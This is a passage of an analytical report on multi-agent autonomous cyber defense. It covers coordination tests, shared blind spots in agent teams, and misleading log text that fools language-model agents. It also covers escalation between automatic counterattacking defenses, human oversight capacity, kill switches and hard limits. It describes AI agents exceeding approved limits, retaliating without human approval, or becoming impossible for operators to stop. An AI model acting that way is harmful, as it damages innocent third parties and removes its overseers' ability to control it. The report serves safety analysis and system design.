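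Researchers can also test whether a team needs its communication channel by blanking every message. If the score stays the same, the team didn't need the messages. If it falls, the cause may only be that the agents never encountered blank messages in training, so the test is worth repeating with messages from a different game.

Finally, they can replace one agent with its counterpart from another training run. A drop in the score would show that the agents had adapted to their particular partners. That would be good evidence of coordination, but also a problem for an organization that wants to update one agent at a time.

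All three need many repetitions, because an evaluator who makes only one comparison could easily mistake variation between runs for teamwork. Rice and colleagues found a gap of up to 14.9 points between two runs of the same KEEP agents, and of 127 points between training runs.

In KEEP, each agent's own circumstances are enough to explain the apparent division of work, without any coordination. King and colleagues trained five separate agents, and TTCP had already divided the network among them. The agent with the largest area examined machines more often, while the other four concentrated on firewall rules. Three agents that defended similar networks also developed similar habits. King and colleagues leave better communication between the agents to future work.

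PUNCH Cyber's agents came third and fourth in CAGE 4 using the same rule in every zone, and the rule as PUNCH Cyber describes it involves no messages. This suggests that agents can defend the network without coordinating, contrary to the announcement by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group that they "must coordinate & communicate their strategy". If a team can do this well without coordination, CAGE 4 is a poor test of coordination.

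Frazer-Nash Consultancy also reported that teams outperformed single agents. That could be because a team can take several actions at once. A better comparison would give the single agent as many actions per step as the whole team.

A limited search found no CAGE 4 team that had run all three experiments. Digital Ants offers a partial comparison. Without pheromone, its sensors took longer to detect threats, so the signal was clearly useful, but its designers had specified what the signal meant.

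### Interference and shared blind spots

Agents can affect each other without helping each other. In CAGE 4, one agent can block a connection that users in another agent's zone need, and the shared score doesn't show which agent blocked it. Replaying the same games with one agent inactive would show whether that agent helps the team overall.

Rice and colleagues measured a related kind of interference by adding a scripted supervisor that knew which machines were compromised and ordered the agents to restore them. Every order was correct when given, yet H-MARL's score fell by 24 points. The extra restorations helped the defense, but the penalties for them outweighed the benefit, partly because the simulator discarded many orders to busy agents and deducted points for them anyway. When the supervisor waited until an agent was idle, the loss disappeared. Part of this problem is specific to how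 CAGE 4 scores actions, but any real defense with two controllers needs a way to tell each of them whether an order took effect.

Agents that share a blind spot can appear well coordinated because they never disagree. PUNCH Cyber's agents all treated a machine as infected if one of its files had a "density" above 0.9, a property that the simulator assigns to files. An attacker whose files stayed below 0.9 could pass through every zone without triggering the rule. If five agents each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1 attack in 100,000 gets past all of them, but if they all miss the same attacks, 1 in 10 does. Researchers need to record which attacks each agent misses to find out which case is closer to the truth, because an average detection rate doesn't distinguish between them.

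### Teams of language models

Language-model agents already know a lot before anyone assigns them to a team, but many of them may share the same knowledge and the same mistakes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose six ways in which such teams can fail, even if one organization controls every agent. Three are especially relevant to a network defense:

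- In an error cascade, one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's evidence. One agent mistakes the nightly backup for data theft, a second suspends the backup account, and a third isolates every machine that the account has used.
- Agents can miscommunicate. One reports that it has "contained" a server, meaning that it blocked the server's internet access. Another takes this to mean that the server is offline, and stops checking it.
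- Agents that run on the same model can all fail on the same input, such as one misleading log entry.

The other three are a tendency to agree with each other, wrong assumptions about what other agents know, and conflicting goals. Reid and colleagues wrote for organizations in general and did not measure how often any of these happens in cyber defense.

The experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover only parts of the list. Pandey and Bhujang showed that false text in a log can mislead a single model, which could be the first step of a cascade. They didn't test whether the error would spread to a second agent.

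The closest evidence on miscommunication comes from *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), which put language-model agents into CAGE 4. Rice and colleagues point to its analysis of 499 decisions from one game. In a group of 101 decisions, the agent typically explained that it was still setting up a decoy, but ordered an analysis anyway. The simulator discards such orders, and the agent had no option to wait. This was a misunderstanding between an agent and the simulator, so it is little evidence of how well agents understand each other. The comparison with a version of KEEP retrained to communicate covered only two games, far too few given how much scores vary.

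Nobody appears to have measured how often defensive agents that use the same model fail together. Pasquini and colleagues' results for agents that repair IT faults give a rough idea of how little a different model might help. Their less obvious attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% of the time against GPT-4o. If both models faced the same attacks, at least 80% of the attacks fooled both, and a GPT-4.1 agent checking a GPT-4o agent's work would have caught at most one in six of the attacks that fooled GPT-4o. Both are old models from a single company, and newer or more varied ones might do better.

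The clearest failure of coordination in a real competition occurred in the AI Cyber Challenge, where the parallel processes of RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain probably duplicated each other's patches. A shared list of finished work might have prevented much of this without the agents having to learn to cooperate.

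## Retaliation and escalation between automated opponents

Agents on one team can share information to stay out of each other's way, but defense systems from different organizations usually share nothing, and either may classify the other as an attacker. The worst likely result is a lost connection if both act only inside their own networks, but if both are allowed to strike outside them, they could wreck each other's systems in response to an attack that neither started.

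Escalation is a sequence in which each side's action leads the other to take a more severe one. There is much less evidence about escalation than about self-attack, and most of it is argument.

### From blocking to retaliation

The table lists, from mildest to most severe, what a defender could do about an intruder working from a server in another country.

| Step | Example | Boundary it crosses |
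|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuse all traffic from the server | None |
| Deceive | Let the intruder steal fake passwords from a decoy | None, if the decoy does nothing on the intruder's machine |
| Ask for help | Persuade a court or the hosting company to shut the server down | None, because someone with authority over the server acts |
| Spy | Enter the server to see what it holds | Computer crime law, and a national border |
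| Disrupt | Crash the server or erase stolen files on it | The same two, now with damage |
| Retaliate | Damage the intruder's other systems after the attack has ended | The same two, and the damage no longer stops anything |

The important boundary is between asking for help and entering the server. Aspen Digital places it at the edge of the defender's network, calling measures inside defense or "active defense" and measures outside offense. But Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), a law firm's alert, uses "active defense" as another name for hacking back, or attacking the attacker's computers in return. A manager who approves "active defense" should therefore ask whose computers it will affect.

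In the US, the main obstacle to hacking back is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing computers without authorization. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Why a Common Lexicon for Cyber Operations Matters* points out that this law doesn't distinguish between starting a hack and responding to one. The paper also stresses that every device is subject to the law of the country it is physically in, even if cloud computing makes it impossible to find out which country that is. An agent about to enter a server may therefore be unable to tell whose law it would break.

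The milder steps also carry risks. A canary token, for example, is a fake document or password that alerts the defender when someone uses it. A token that only sends an alert poses little risk, but one that runs code on the thief's computer could cross the boundary. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises companies to audit such measures.

Action against outside systems can cause harm even when a court has made it legal. Buchalter (2026), another law firm, describes how Microsoft has used civil lawsuits to take down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Zetter (2014), in *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, reported that one Microsoft operation against two botnets disabled thousands of unrelated internet domains.

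### How two defenses could end up fighting each other

Suppose a bank and a hospital in different countries each run a defense that counterattacks automatically. Each defense is set to disable as many of the attacker's machines as the attack disabled, which sounds fair.

1. An intruder takes over a hospital server and attacks the bank from it. The bank loses 16 machines.
2. The bank's defense traces the attack to the hospital. The traffic really did come from there, but the defense mistakes the last machine in the chain for the attacker.
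3. It disables 16 hospital machines. Eight others depend on those and fail as well, so the hospital loses 24.
4. The hospital's defense detects an attack from the bank. Its attribution is correct, but it doesn't take into account what provoked the bank. It disables 24 of the bank's machines, and another 12 fail with them.
5. The bank's defense now has what looks like proof that the hospital is hostile, and it replies to the loss of 36 machines.

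After four replies, the bank and the hospital have lost a total of 211 machines, but the intruder attacked only 16 of them. If each reply takes 30 seconds, the exchange lasts two minutes.

Let a be the damage a defense aims to do for each unit of damage it suffered, and d the damage it actually does for each unit it aimed for. If the first attack does damage D₀, the nth reply does

$$D_n = D_0\,(a\,d)^n$$

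An exchange between two automated defenses escalates whenever a × d is greater than one, where a is the damage each defense aims to inflict as a multiple of its own loss, and d is the actual damage, including side effects, as a multiple of the damage intended. If a is 1 and d is 1.5, the exchange escalates even though each side aims for a proportionate response. For it to shrink, each defense would have to aim for less than two thirds of its own loss. In practice, neither side could calculate this figure, because it depends on which of the other side's machines rely on each other.

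Three kinds of limit would change the outcome. The table shows how many machines fail in total, counting at most four replies.

| Limit | Machines lost |
|---|---|
| None | 211 |
| No reply may target more than 10 machines | 76 |
| Neither side may target more than 10 machines in the whole incident | 46 |
| The hospital may not act outside its network | 40 |
| The bank may not act outside its network | 16 |

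A ban on acting outside one's own network works best, and only one side needs it. If the bank just blocks the hospital's address, the hospital loses only its connection to the bank. If only the hospital has the ban, the exchange stops after the bank's first reply, but the bank will strike again each time the intruder attacks.

A ceiling on each reply keeps the replies from growing, but the two defenses could still go on disabling 15 machines at a time until they ran out of machines. A ceiling for the whole incident does end the exchange, provided that each defense counts all the replies as part of one incident.

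Delay helps only if somebody uses the time. Suppose every outside reply waits 15 minutes, and with probability s a person finds the hijacked server and cancels the reply. On average the exchange then dies out if

$$a\,d\,(1-s)<1$$

In the example, s has to be above one third. If s is one half, the average total is 64 machines. The delay reduces the bank's protection only slightly, because the bank can block the hospital's address at once and hold back only the outside reply. The hospital could also use the time to check its own traffic records, which would show that its server attacked first.

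The sequence can happen only if both parties hit back automatically. Most hospitals have no system that does this, and using one in the US would probably be illegal. So today the exchange would most likely end with the bank's first counterattack, leaving the hospital with 24 broken machines and a good reason to sue. The risk of a longer exchange grows as more organizations are allowed to hit back. An intruder who knew which organizations had this permission could also set two of them against each other by choosing which server to hijack.

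### What is known about MonsterMind

The best-known plan for automatic retaliation is MonsterMind, and nearly everything public about it comes from Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor. He told the journalist James Bamford, in an interview *Wired* published in August 2014, that the agency was developing the program when he left in 2013.

According to Zetter, MonsterMind's algorithms would search huge collections of metadata (records of which computers connect to which, and when) for signs of a foreign attack, then block the attack automatically. Snowden suggested that it could one day also counterattack without human involvement. Other reports made retaliation sound more definite. Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) described a system that would detect an attack and automatically launch a counterattack. This is a large difference, because blocking is the first step on the scale and a counterattack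 is one of the last.

Snowden's main worry was misattribution. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* quotes his example of someone in China who makes an attack appear to come from Russia, so that the US ends up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". The cryptographer Matt Blaze told Zetter that anyone building such a system would know that attackers work through innocent people's machines, but that this didn't make hacking back any less problematic. A defender who knows that servers can be hijacked may still be unable to tell whether a particular one has been.

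Snowden didn't specify whether a counterstrike would disable the attacking computer or only the malicious tools on it. Zetter wrote that it was unclear whether MonsterMind existed, or whether it was the same thing as Plan X, a $110 million DARPA research program on cyberwarfare. The NSA declined to discuss the details. These accounts contain no evidence that MonsterMind ever ran. The most we can conclude is that, according to one insider, the agency was working on automatic defense and might have extended it to retaliation.

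Snowden also claimed that the NSA accidentally broke a major Syrian router in 2012 while trying to hack it, and temporarily crippled internet access in Syria. If that is true, even an operation that people planned could do far more damage than they intended.

### Arguments over hacking back

The case for letting companies hack back starts with their knowledge of attackers. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an email company whose security team has mapped the servers of a gang that impersonates it. The law treats attacking those servers very differently from defending against them, and the paper argues that this difference is becoming more harmful. Disabling the servers could also protect the gang's next victim, whereas blocking the gang protects only the company that does it. Companies also own most of the infrastructure that criminals attack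 and abuse, and police operations such as the FBI's removal of PlugX are slow.

Opponents of private offensive operations point out that the harm may fall on others. Citizen Lab's *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (2026) summarizes an essay by its director, Ron Deibert, who argues that such operations would complicate oversight, create counterintelligence risks and strengthen a corrupt industry. The law firm Steptoe warns that operations against criminals could escalate campaigns by hostile states that work with those criminals, and could make the participating companies targets.

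The email company's example supports some kind of outside action, but it is weak support for automating that action. The company's advantage comes from having investigated the gang before acting. An agent that responds within seconds loses that advantage and can base its response on little more than the address the traffic came from.

### The American program of August 2026

US policy changed quickly in 2026. In March, a new national cyber strategy called for companies to help disrupt adversaries' networks. CyberScoop reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then said he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign". In August, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted companies take part in offensive cyber operations against foreign criminal groups.

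The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) covers both secret surveillance and operations that disrupt or destroy systems, but it doesn't legalize private retaliation in general. Companies propose operations, and one official from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security must coordinate and approve each operation in writing before anyone acts. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that the program relies on an exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for law enforcement and intelligence agencies. That exception still doesn't cover a company that hacks back on its own initiative.

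Mayer Brown also reads one phrase in the memorandum as a hint that government staff, not companies, would carry out the operations. Other passages suggest that companies would. The memorandum defines participating companies as firms authorized to conduct cyber operations, and it requires a company to stop if it discovers that an operation has exceeded its approved limits.

Unlike the bank and the hospital, the program has no ban on outside action, but it keeps the other two limits. Operations must wait for written approval, and the two officials may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company would forfeit if it broke its contract.

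The protection against misattribution is weaker. Officials are to assume that a foreign group does not belong to a government unless clear intelligence shows that it does, so a group whose ties are unclear is by default a permissible target. The rule about stopping gives three examples of mistakes, all involving Americans or systems in the US. Whether that rule would protect a foreign hospital with a hijacked server depends on how officials word each approval.

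Requiring approval for each operation seems to rule out a system like MonsterMind that picks its own targets, but not an AI agent that carries out an operation officials have already approved. The memorandum encourages automation to streamline the program. Crowell & Moring warns that AI agents make an operation more likely to exceed its approved limits, and that a company could lose its bond or face lawsuits "at machine speed".

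The program may turn out to be small. Bailey (2026) doubts in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that executives of large companies will accept such poorly defined legal and operational risks. The officials had until 11 October to write the operating procedures. Four days after that deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that payment and legal protections for the companies were still unresolved.

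### Restraint at human speed and at machine speed

States have attacked each other's networks for decades, so far mostly with restraint. Kraprayoon and Ee, in *When AI runs the operations* (Just Security), describe continuous, low-intensity competition in which states usually keep their operations below the level that would cause serious escalation. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the risk of escalation as a disadvantage of attacking. It also describes cyber conflict as moving at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels.

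If that is right, a fast exchange between two defenses need not become a conflict between two governments, because officials would still have days to find out what happened and decide not to retaliate.

This record is reassuring about people, but it is weak evidence about automatic replies. States held back because officials weighed the consequences before they acted, and an automatic reply skips that step. In the example, 195 machines fail in two minutes, before most officials would have heard of the attack. Officials could still choose not to escalate further, but by then a hospital would be disabled and each government would have evidence of an attack by the other.

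Dotterrer and colleagues describe a "control deficit", a widening gap between what AI agents can do in cyberspace and people's ability to control them. They argue that this gap sustains itself because operators don't trust agents they can't understand or predict, so organizations hold off on using them, and nobody gains the experience needed to write good rules. They also worry that opponents' adoption of the same technology pushes defenders to deploy agents before anyone has solved these problems.

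Dotterrer and colleagues use "escalation risks" mostly to mean that AI gives more people the ability to attack, which is closer to an arms race than to retaliation. Their analysis is expert judgment based on three months of weekly discussions among researchers at a US military institute. They did not measure how agents behave toward each other.

Dotterrer and colleagues' discussion of the law of armed conflict bears more directly on retaliation. That law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to keep civilian harm proportionate, and it assumes that a human does the reasoning. They ask how anyone could ensure compliance if no human does. They also suggest that agents might sometimes comply better than people, whose judgment suffers under stress. That may be true when the facts are clear. But the bank's defense went wrong because it lacked information about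 who controlled the hospital's server, and freedom from stress would not have supplied that information.

Kraprayoon and Ee look further ahead, to highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs), AI systems that could run sophisticated attacks for weeks or months without human direction. They expect such agents to be extremely valuable to states and to speed up operations. Cheaper attacks would probably be more frequent, including against military networks, which would create more chances for an accident. An accident would be most dangerous on a network that also serves nuclear forces, because a government might have very little time to work out whether the intrusion was a mistake. The danger would be greater still if operators could no longer stop their agent, since neither government could end the exchange by ordering its own side to stand down.

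Automation may not favor attackers this much. An analysis in Lawfare argues that defense has more to gain from AI than offense does, because offense depends on deception and defense on detection. But provoking an automatic retaliator takes very little deception. The intruder in the example only had to attack from somebody else's server, as many attackers already do.

The debate has almost no direct evidence so far. Snowden described a plan, HACCAs are a projection, and even *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, a paper on the ethics of such conflicts, calls them "emerging and/or anticipated". The Cyber Grand Challenge did set automated systems against each other, but its rules rewarded attacking any rival, whether or not that rival had attacked first, so it can't show whether such systems would retaliate or hold back.

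*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, which focuses on energy systems, proposes explicit thresholds at which a human must intervene. The edge of the defender's own network is a sensible place for one, because a defense can quickly undo a mistaken block on a hospital's connection but can't stop the hospital from retaliating against a mistaken attack.

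## Human authority over defensive agents

A threshold at which a human must intervene leaves open what that person has to do. An analyst might have to approve an action in advance, or might only read about it the next morning. People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely enough to cover four quite different arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the person must know | Time for a decision | How it fails |
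|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Whether the alarm is real, and what the action would break | Minutes, while the attack continues | Requests pile up, or the person stops checking them |
| Veto within a time limit | The same, and how much time is left | Whatever the limit allows | Nobody looks in time, and a wrong action goes ahead |
| Set policy and watch | How the agents turn rules into actions, and what normal operation looks like | Hours or days to set policy, minutes to step in | The policy doesn't fit a new situation, or the trouble is hard to see |
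| Review afterwards | What the agents did and why | Hours to weeks | The harm has already happened |

Approval and a veto differ mainly in what happens when nobody responds. An agent that needs approval does nothing, while one subject only to a veto acts. As with unanswered alarms in LISYS, the better default depends on which mistake does more harm.

One defense can use all four arrangements. In the small office, an agent could block an outside address for ten minutes and leave the review for later, because a mistaken block would soon expire. It could give an analyst a few minutes to veto isolating a laptop, and wait for approval before isolating the payroll server.

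### How many decisions one person can make

Let λ be the number of alarms per hour, m the minutes a person needs for each decision, and s the number of people on duty. Each person then has

$$w=\frac{\lambda\,m}{s}$$

minutes of work per hour. If w is above 60, the team can't keep up.

The single detector in an office of two dozen people raised about 1,010 alarms a day, or 42 an hour. At five minutes per decision, that is 210 minutes of work every hour, or 105 minutes for each of two analysts. Keeping up would take four people on duty around the clock, which means about 17 full-time employees.

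If the two analysts do the job properly, approval becomes a bottleneck. They can handle 24 of the 42 alarms that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by 18 an hour. Less than two hours into the shift, a new alarm has to wait 85 minutes, as long as the entire phishing campaign Microsoft described.

If analysts insist on clearing the queue, approval becomes a formality. They have just under three minutes for each decision that needs five, so they must skip some checks. An analyst who approves everything will authorize about 1,000 wrongful responses a day, the same number the agents would have carried out alone.

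Delays become serious even before the workload reaches 60 minutes per hour. Suppose one analyst handles alarms that arrive at random, and some take much longer to judge than others. A standard queueing formula gives the average time from alarm to decision:

$$\frac{m}{1-\lambda m/60}$$

In a simple queue where one analyst takes five minutes on average to decide on each alarm, the average time from alarm to decision is 10 minutes at six alarms an hour, 30 minutes at ten and an hour at eleven. Vetoes face the same delay. At ten alarms an hour, the analyst has a 39% chance of deciding within a 15-minute limit. Real attacks make the delay worse because they can set off many alarms at once, and attackers can add false alarms on purpose.

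Filtering alarms helps far more than hiring people. If a second, independent agent must confirm each alarm before a person sees it, about 11 a day remain, which one person can review in less than an hour. If the second agent repeats a tenth of the first one's mistakes, about 110 a day remain. Reviewing those takes 23 minutes of each hour, which one person on duty can still manage.

### Evidence on overload and misplaced trust

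In the Dropzone AI survey, 55% of alerts were never investigated, which suggests that many teams are already past this limit. But Dropzone sells a product for this problem, and teams may also have sensibly chosen to ignore unimportant alerts. The survey is therefore better evidence of a backlog than of fatigue.

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measured how often security analysts approve a defensive agent's wrong advice. An older paper, *Mixed-initiative security agents* (2009), cites several user studies in which people struggled with security decisions because they lacked information. It also warns that when rigid automation fails, it can leave users more confused and less capable. The software executive described much the same lack of information to Forlini, saying that approvers see a recommendation but not the systems it affects.

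People can contribute a lot when they have enough information and time. In the test by Nyberg and colleagues, five people with a dashboard caused far less disruption than the automated defenders did. Because they were making their own decisions, the test doesn't show how well they would have caught an agent's mistakes.

Better filtering could encourage careless approval. If 91% of confirmed alarms are real, an analyst who approves every request without reading it will be right 91% of the time. An organization can't tell this analyst from a careful one by approval rate alone. It could check by occasionally inserting a request that is clearly wrong but harmless if approved, and recording how often analysts reject it.

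### Guiding a swarm without steering it

Haack, Fink and colleagues, who developed Digital Ants, wanted to remove people from the queue entirely. Their paper *Mixed-Initiative Cyber Security* (2009) argues that a defense should combine people, who are slow but adaptable, with machines, which are fast but specialized. In a mixed-initiative system, either a person or an agent can start an action or ask the other for help.

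Haack and colleagues argue in their 2011 paper that existing defenses place people too low in the control structure, where they face too many urgent decisions. Information also moves slowly between people, and legal or language barriers can keep them from cooperating in a crisis. In Digital Ants, the human supervisor therefore gives general guidance to the Sergeant, which turns it into policy for every machine in the enclave. The supervisor can also adjust how strongly the swarm responds to evidence and how much crowding it tolerates.

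In the 2009 design, the Sentinels, which guard individual machines, rate each finding from −1 (confidently normal) to +1 (confidently suspicious). They ask the supervisor only about findings near zero, where the evidence is ambiguous. They share confident classifications with Sentinels on similar machines, so nobody has to answer the same question repeatedly. However, this sharing also means that one hurried answer could cause Sentinels on many machines to ignore an intruder.

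PNNL lets supervisors inspect anything but discourages direct control because it would destroy the swarm's "natural adaptation". This concern has some merit, since the swarm learns where to search from the rewards its sensors earn, and a supervisor who kept moving sensors by hand would interfere with that learning. But the designers also hold that people remain responsible for their automated systems. If an agent isolated a hospital server and the supervisor could only adjust the swarm's tolerance for crowding, the supervisor would be responsible for an action they could not directly reverse.

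A direct stop needn't interfere much with adaptation. A supervisor could halt all response actions while the sensors kept searching and the Sentinels kept learning. A real intruder would face less resistance until somebody restarted the response actions, which is a good reason to allow a stop for one machine or one type of action as well as for the whole network.

Human supervision of the agents remained largely untested. In 2009 the team planned user studies to compare versions of the supervisor's screen. Two years later, Haack and colleagues still called their interfaces conceptual and wrote that the final one would need usability engineering. Nobody appears to have tested whether a supervisor could recognize a harmful swarm, choose the right setting or stop the agents in time. The claim that direct control harms adaptation also does not seem to be based on an experiment.

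### Changing priorities during an attack

A supervisor who sets policy may need to change it quickly. A hospital might normally care most about protecting records, then decide during an attack that keeping its systems running matters more. The supervisor can't simply tell a trained agent to make this change, because the reward used in training fixed the agent's priorities.

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, change the agent's behavior without retraining it. They combine its original policy with a second one that favors actions protecting whatever the operator has chosen. The probability of action a after observation o becomes

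$$\pi(a\mid o)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{original}}(a\mid o)+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{priority}}(a\mid o)$$

At α = 0 the agent behaves as before, and at α = 1 it follows only the operator's priority. The adaptive version uses α = 1 whenever it observes that an attacker has affected a priority server, and α = 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested this in a modified version of the CAGE Challenge 2 simulator, with one defensive agent and no human participants. They trained five agents for each setup and averaged their results over 100 games. The ordinary score, which is at best zero, deliberately left out attacks on the priority servers. A separate measure recorded the attacker's damage to those servers. These are the results when the priority was availability, which covered all types of priority server:

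| Defender | 16 machines: score | 16 machines: damage | 46 machines: score | 46 machines: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | −3,199 | 0.61 | −8,343 | 0.56 |
| Original agent | −588 | 0.61 | −2,102 | 0.59 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | −1,947 | 0.15 | −11,627 | 0.14 |
| Priority only (α = 1) | −5,492 | 0.09 | −29,726 | 0.08 |
| Adaptive | −1,842 | 0.08 | −11,206 | 0.08 |
| Retrained with a bonus for protecting the servers | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,974 | 0.48 |

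The original agent protected the priority servers no better than an agent that only watched. Adaptive shaping greatly reduced the damage on both networks. Retraining did better on both measures on the small network, but on the larger one the retrained agent left the servers almost unprotected.

The results only partly support Mujtaba and colleagues' conclusion that the adaptive method preserves the agent's core performance. On the larger network, the adaptive agent's ordinary score was worse than that of an agent that took no defensive action. The score fell much less, to −3,264, when the priority was confidentiality, which involved fewer servers. An operator who prioritizes too many things may therefore leave the rest of the network badly defended.

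The adaptive rule also reacts late, only after the attacker has affected a priority server. The damage measure counts only what the attacker does, not the service that users lose while the agent restores a server, so a low damage figure for availability doesn't rule out self-attack.

The main advance for human authority is speed, because an operator could change priorities during an incident without waiting for a new agent. It is unknown whether operators would choose sensible values of α. To do so, they would need to understand that protecting the chosen servers completely can do more harm than leaving the agent alone.

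### Asking a person only when the agents are unsure

Another way to save human attention is to send people only the doubtful cases. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) propose two agents, one rewarded most for stopping threats and the other for preventing unjustified disruption. Both can choose only steps that the investigation allows at that point, so neither can go straight from a first alert to a drastic response.

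The system calls in a person if the agents disagree too much or if its "explainability-transparency score" is too low. This score is a weighted average of how clear the explanation is, how much relevant evidence the system has, and how confident it is in the action, so a clear explanation can partly make up for low confidence. The separate limit on disagreement provides some protection against this.

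Zhang and colleagues tested the system on CICIoT2023, a public data set of laboratory traffic from connected devices. The system detected 96.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, while three other detectors wrongly flagged between 8.4% and 11.2%. Without the cautious agent, the system wrongly flagged 21.2%.

The published rates imply that roughly 85% of the test cases were attacks, a far higher share than the office would see. If the same 1.8% false-alarm rate applied to each of the office's million daily events, the system would produce about 18,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 1,900 would be real. This comparison is rough because the system might group many events into one case, but the test is still weak evidence of how the system would perform where attacks are rare.

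No human overseers took part, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the system would have called one, so readers can't work out how many analysts it needs. They suggest grouping related requests and giving each analyst a "fatigue budget", a maximum number of requests per period, with less risky requests held for later review. The proposal is reasonable but untested, and an attacker could try to use up the budget by creating many ambiguous events.

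Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two agents with the same blind spot would also agree on a wrong action and might never ask a person. A simpler problem is that their published procedure lists "simulate or execute" the chosen action before it checks whether to involve a person. If a programmer chose to execute at that step, the system would ask for permission only after acting.

### What the rules require

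The US military's best-known rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, doesn't cover defensive cyber agents. Its 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it explicitly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, whether they attack or defend. The directive's special reviews for autonomous weapons therefore don't apply to these agents, though cyber operations are still subject to the law of armed conflict and other military orders.

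US guidance on protecting networks allows automatic action under rules that people set in advance. In one example from NSA's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar*, the system detects unusual behavior by a user and ends the connection. People decide the policy and can inspect the logs, but the example includes no step for a person to approve the disconnection. The rule is stricter for action against other people's computers. The August 2026 memorandum on operations against foreign criminal groups requires two officials to approve each operation in writing.

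The European Union's AI Act has general requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and stop it. AI that serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure counts as high-risk. But the act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so these requirements probably wouldn't apply to many defensive agents.

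### Supervision in the US Army

Few binding rules govern individual actions, so much depends on what each organization decides. The US Army, for example, wants human control but also believes that people are too slow. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes an April 2026 exercise about an opponent whose AI attacked faster than human defenders could respond. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, warned that the Army would fall further behind unless AI did more than assist people, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

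That same month, his command set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for particular jobs, such as analyzing a compromised machine. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the agents first work in an isolated test environment, where people check and retrain them before gradually letting them work on the Army's live network. Eubank said in October that none had "strayed." That is encouraging, but Eubank is responsible for the program and was speaking after only a few months.

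Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that Eubank also said all work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop". A governance board decides which tasks an agent may eventually do unsupervised, and the agent teams check in with their human team daily. A daily check-in alone would be closer to reviewing actions afterwards than to approving each one, so it is unclear what "human-in-the-loop" means in practice here.

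The Army may want to loosen control because checking agents' work could take many reviewers. According to Eubank, an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If checking the result took a tenth of the original effort, it would still take more than 12 working days, so one agent could keep about six reviewers busy.

The Army's Project Griffin would go further. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* describes a planned system meant to respond automatically when suspicious activity meets set thresholds. Its possible actions range from temporary firewall blocks to patching, DefenseScoop reports. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, expects it to work with a human operator at first and perhaps autonomously later.

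The Army's requirements for cybersecurity agents give people several ways to control the agents without having to approve every action. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) lists adjustable confidence thresholds, a record of every action, a "master kill switch" that stops pending higher-level actions within seconds, and an undo function. The Army needs both the kill switch and the undo function because stopping pending actions doesn't reconnect a machine that an agent has already isolated. These are specifications for a pilot program, and the Army has published no test of whether an operator would notice a mistake soon enough to use these controls.

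The Army's plans also extend beyond defense. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) reports on documents that show the military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. An undo function would be of little use in such attacks.

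## Limits enforced by the system itself

A kill switch only helps if somebody presses it, and overnight there may be nobody watching. A multi-agent defense system therefore also needs limits that it enforces without human action.

These limits must be enforced outside the agents they restrain. A language model instructed not to isolate the payroll server may still try to do so after reading a misleading log entry, but the attempt does no harm if the firewall blocks the command.

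The table grades the support for each limit. "Field record" means experience on working networks, "experiment" means a controlled test, "design analysis" means a study of how a system should behave, and "argument" means reasoning alone. Much of the field record consists of failures that happened when a limit was missing, which is weaker evidence than measured success with the limit in place.

| Limit | What it prevents | Main cost | Best support |
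|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | An agent using tools that its job doesn't require | Extra checks and handovers take time | Design analysis |
| Protected-asset list | Drastic action against vital machines or files | Intruders on those machines may stay longer | Field record (a failure without it) |
| Group-wide cap | Many small actions adding up to an outage | A large attack can exceed the cap | Argument |
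| Hard action constraints | A learning agent taking a forbidden action | No exceptions, even justified ones | Design analysis |
| Automatic expiry | Mistakes that last because nobody notices them | A real attacker may get back in | Field record (one success) |
| Tested rollback | Lasting damage from a bad change | Undoing a repair reopens the flaw | Field record (a failure without it) |
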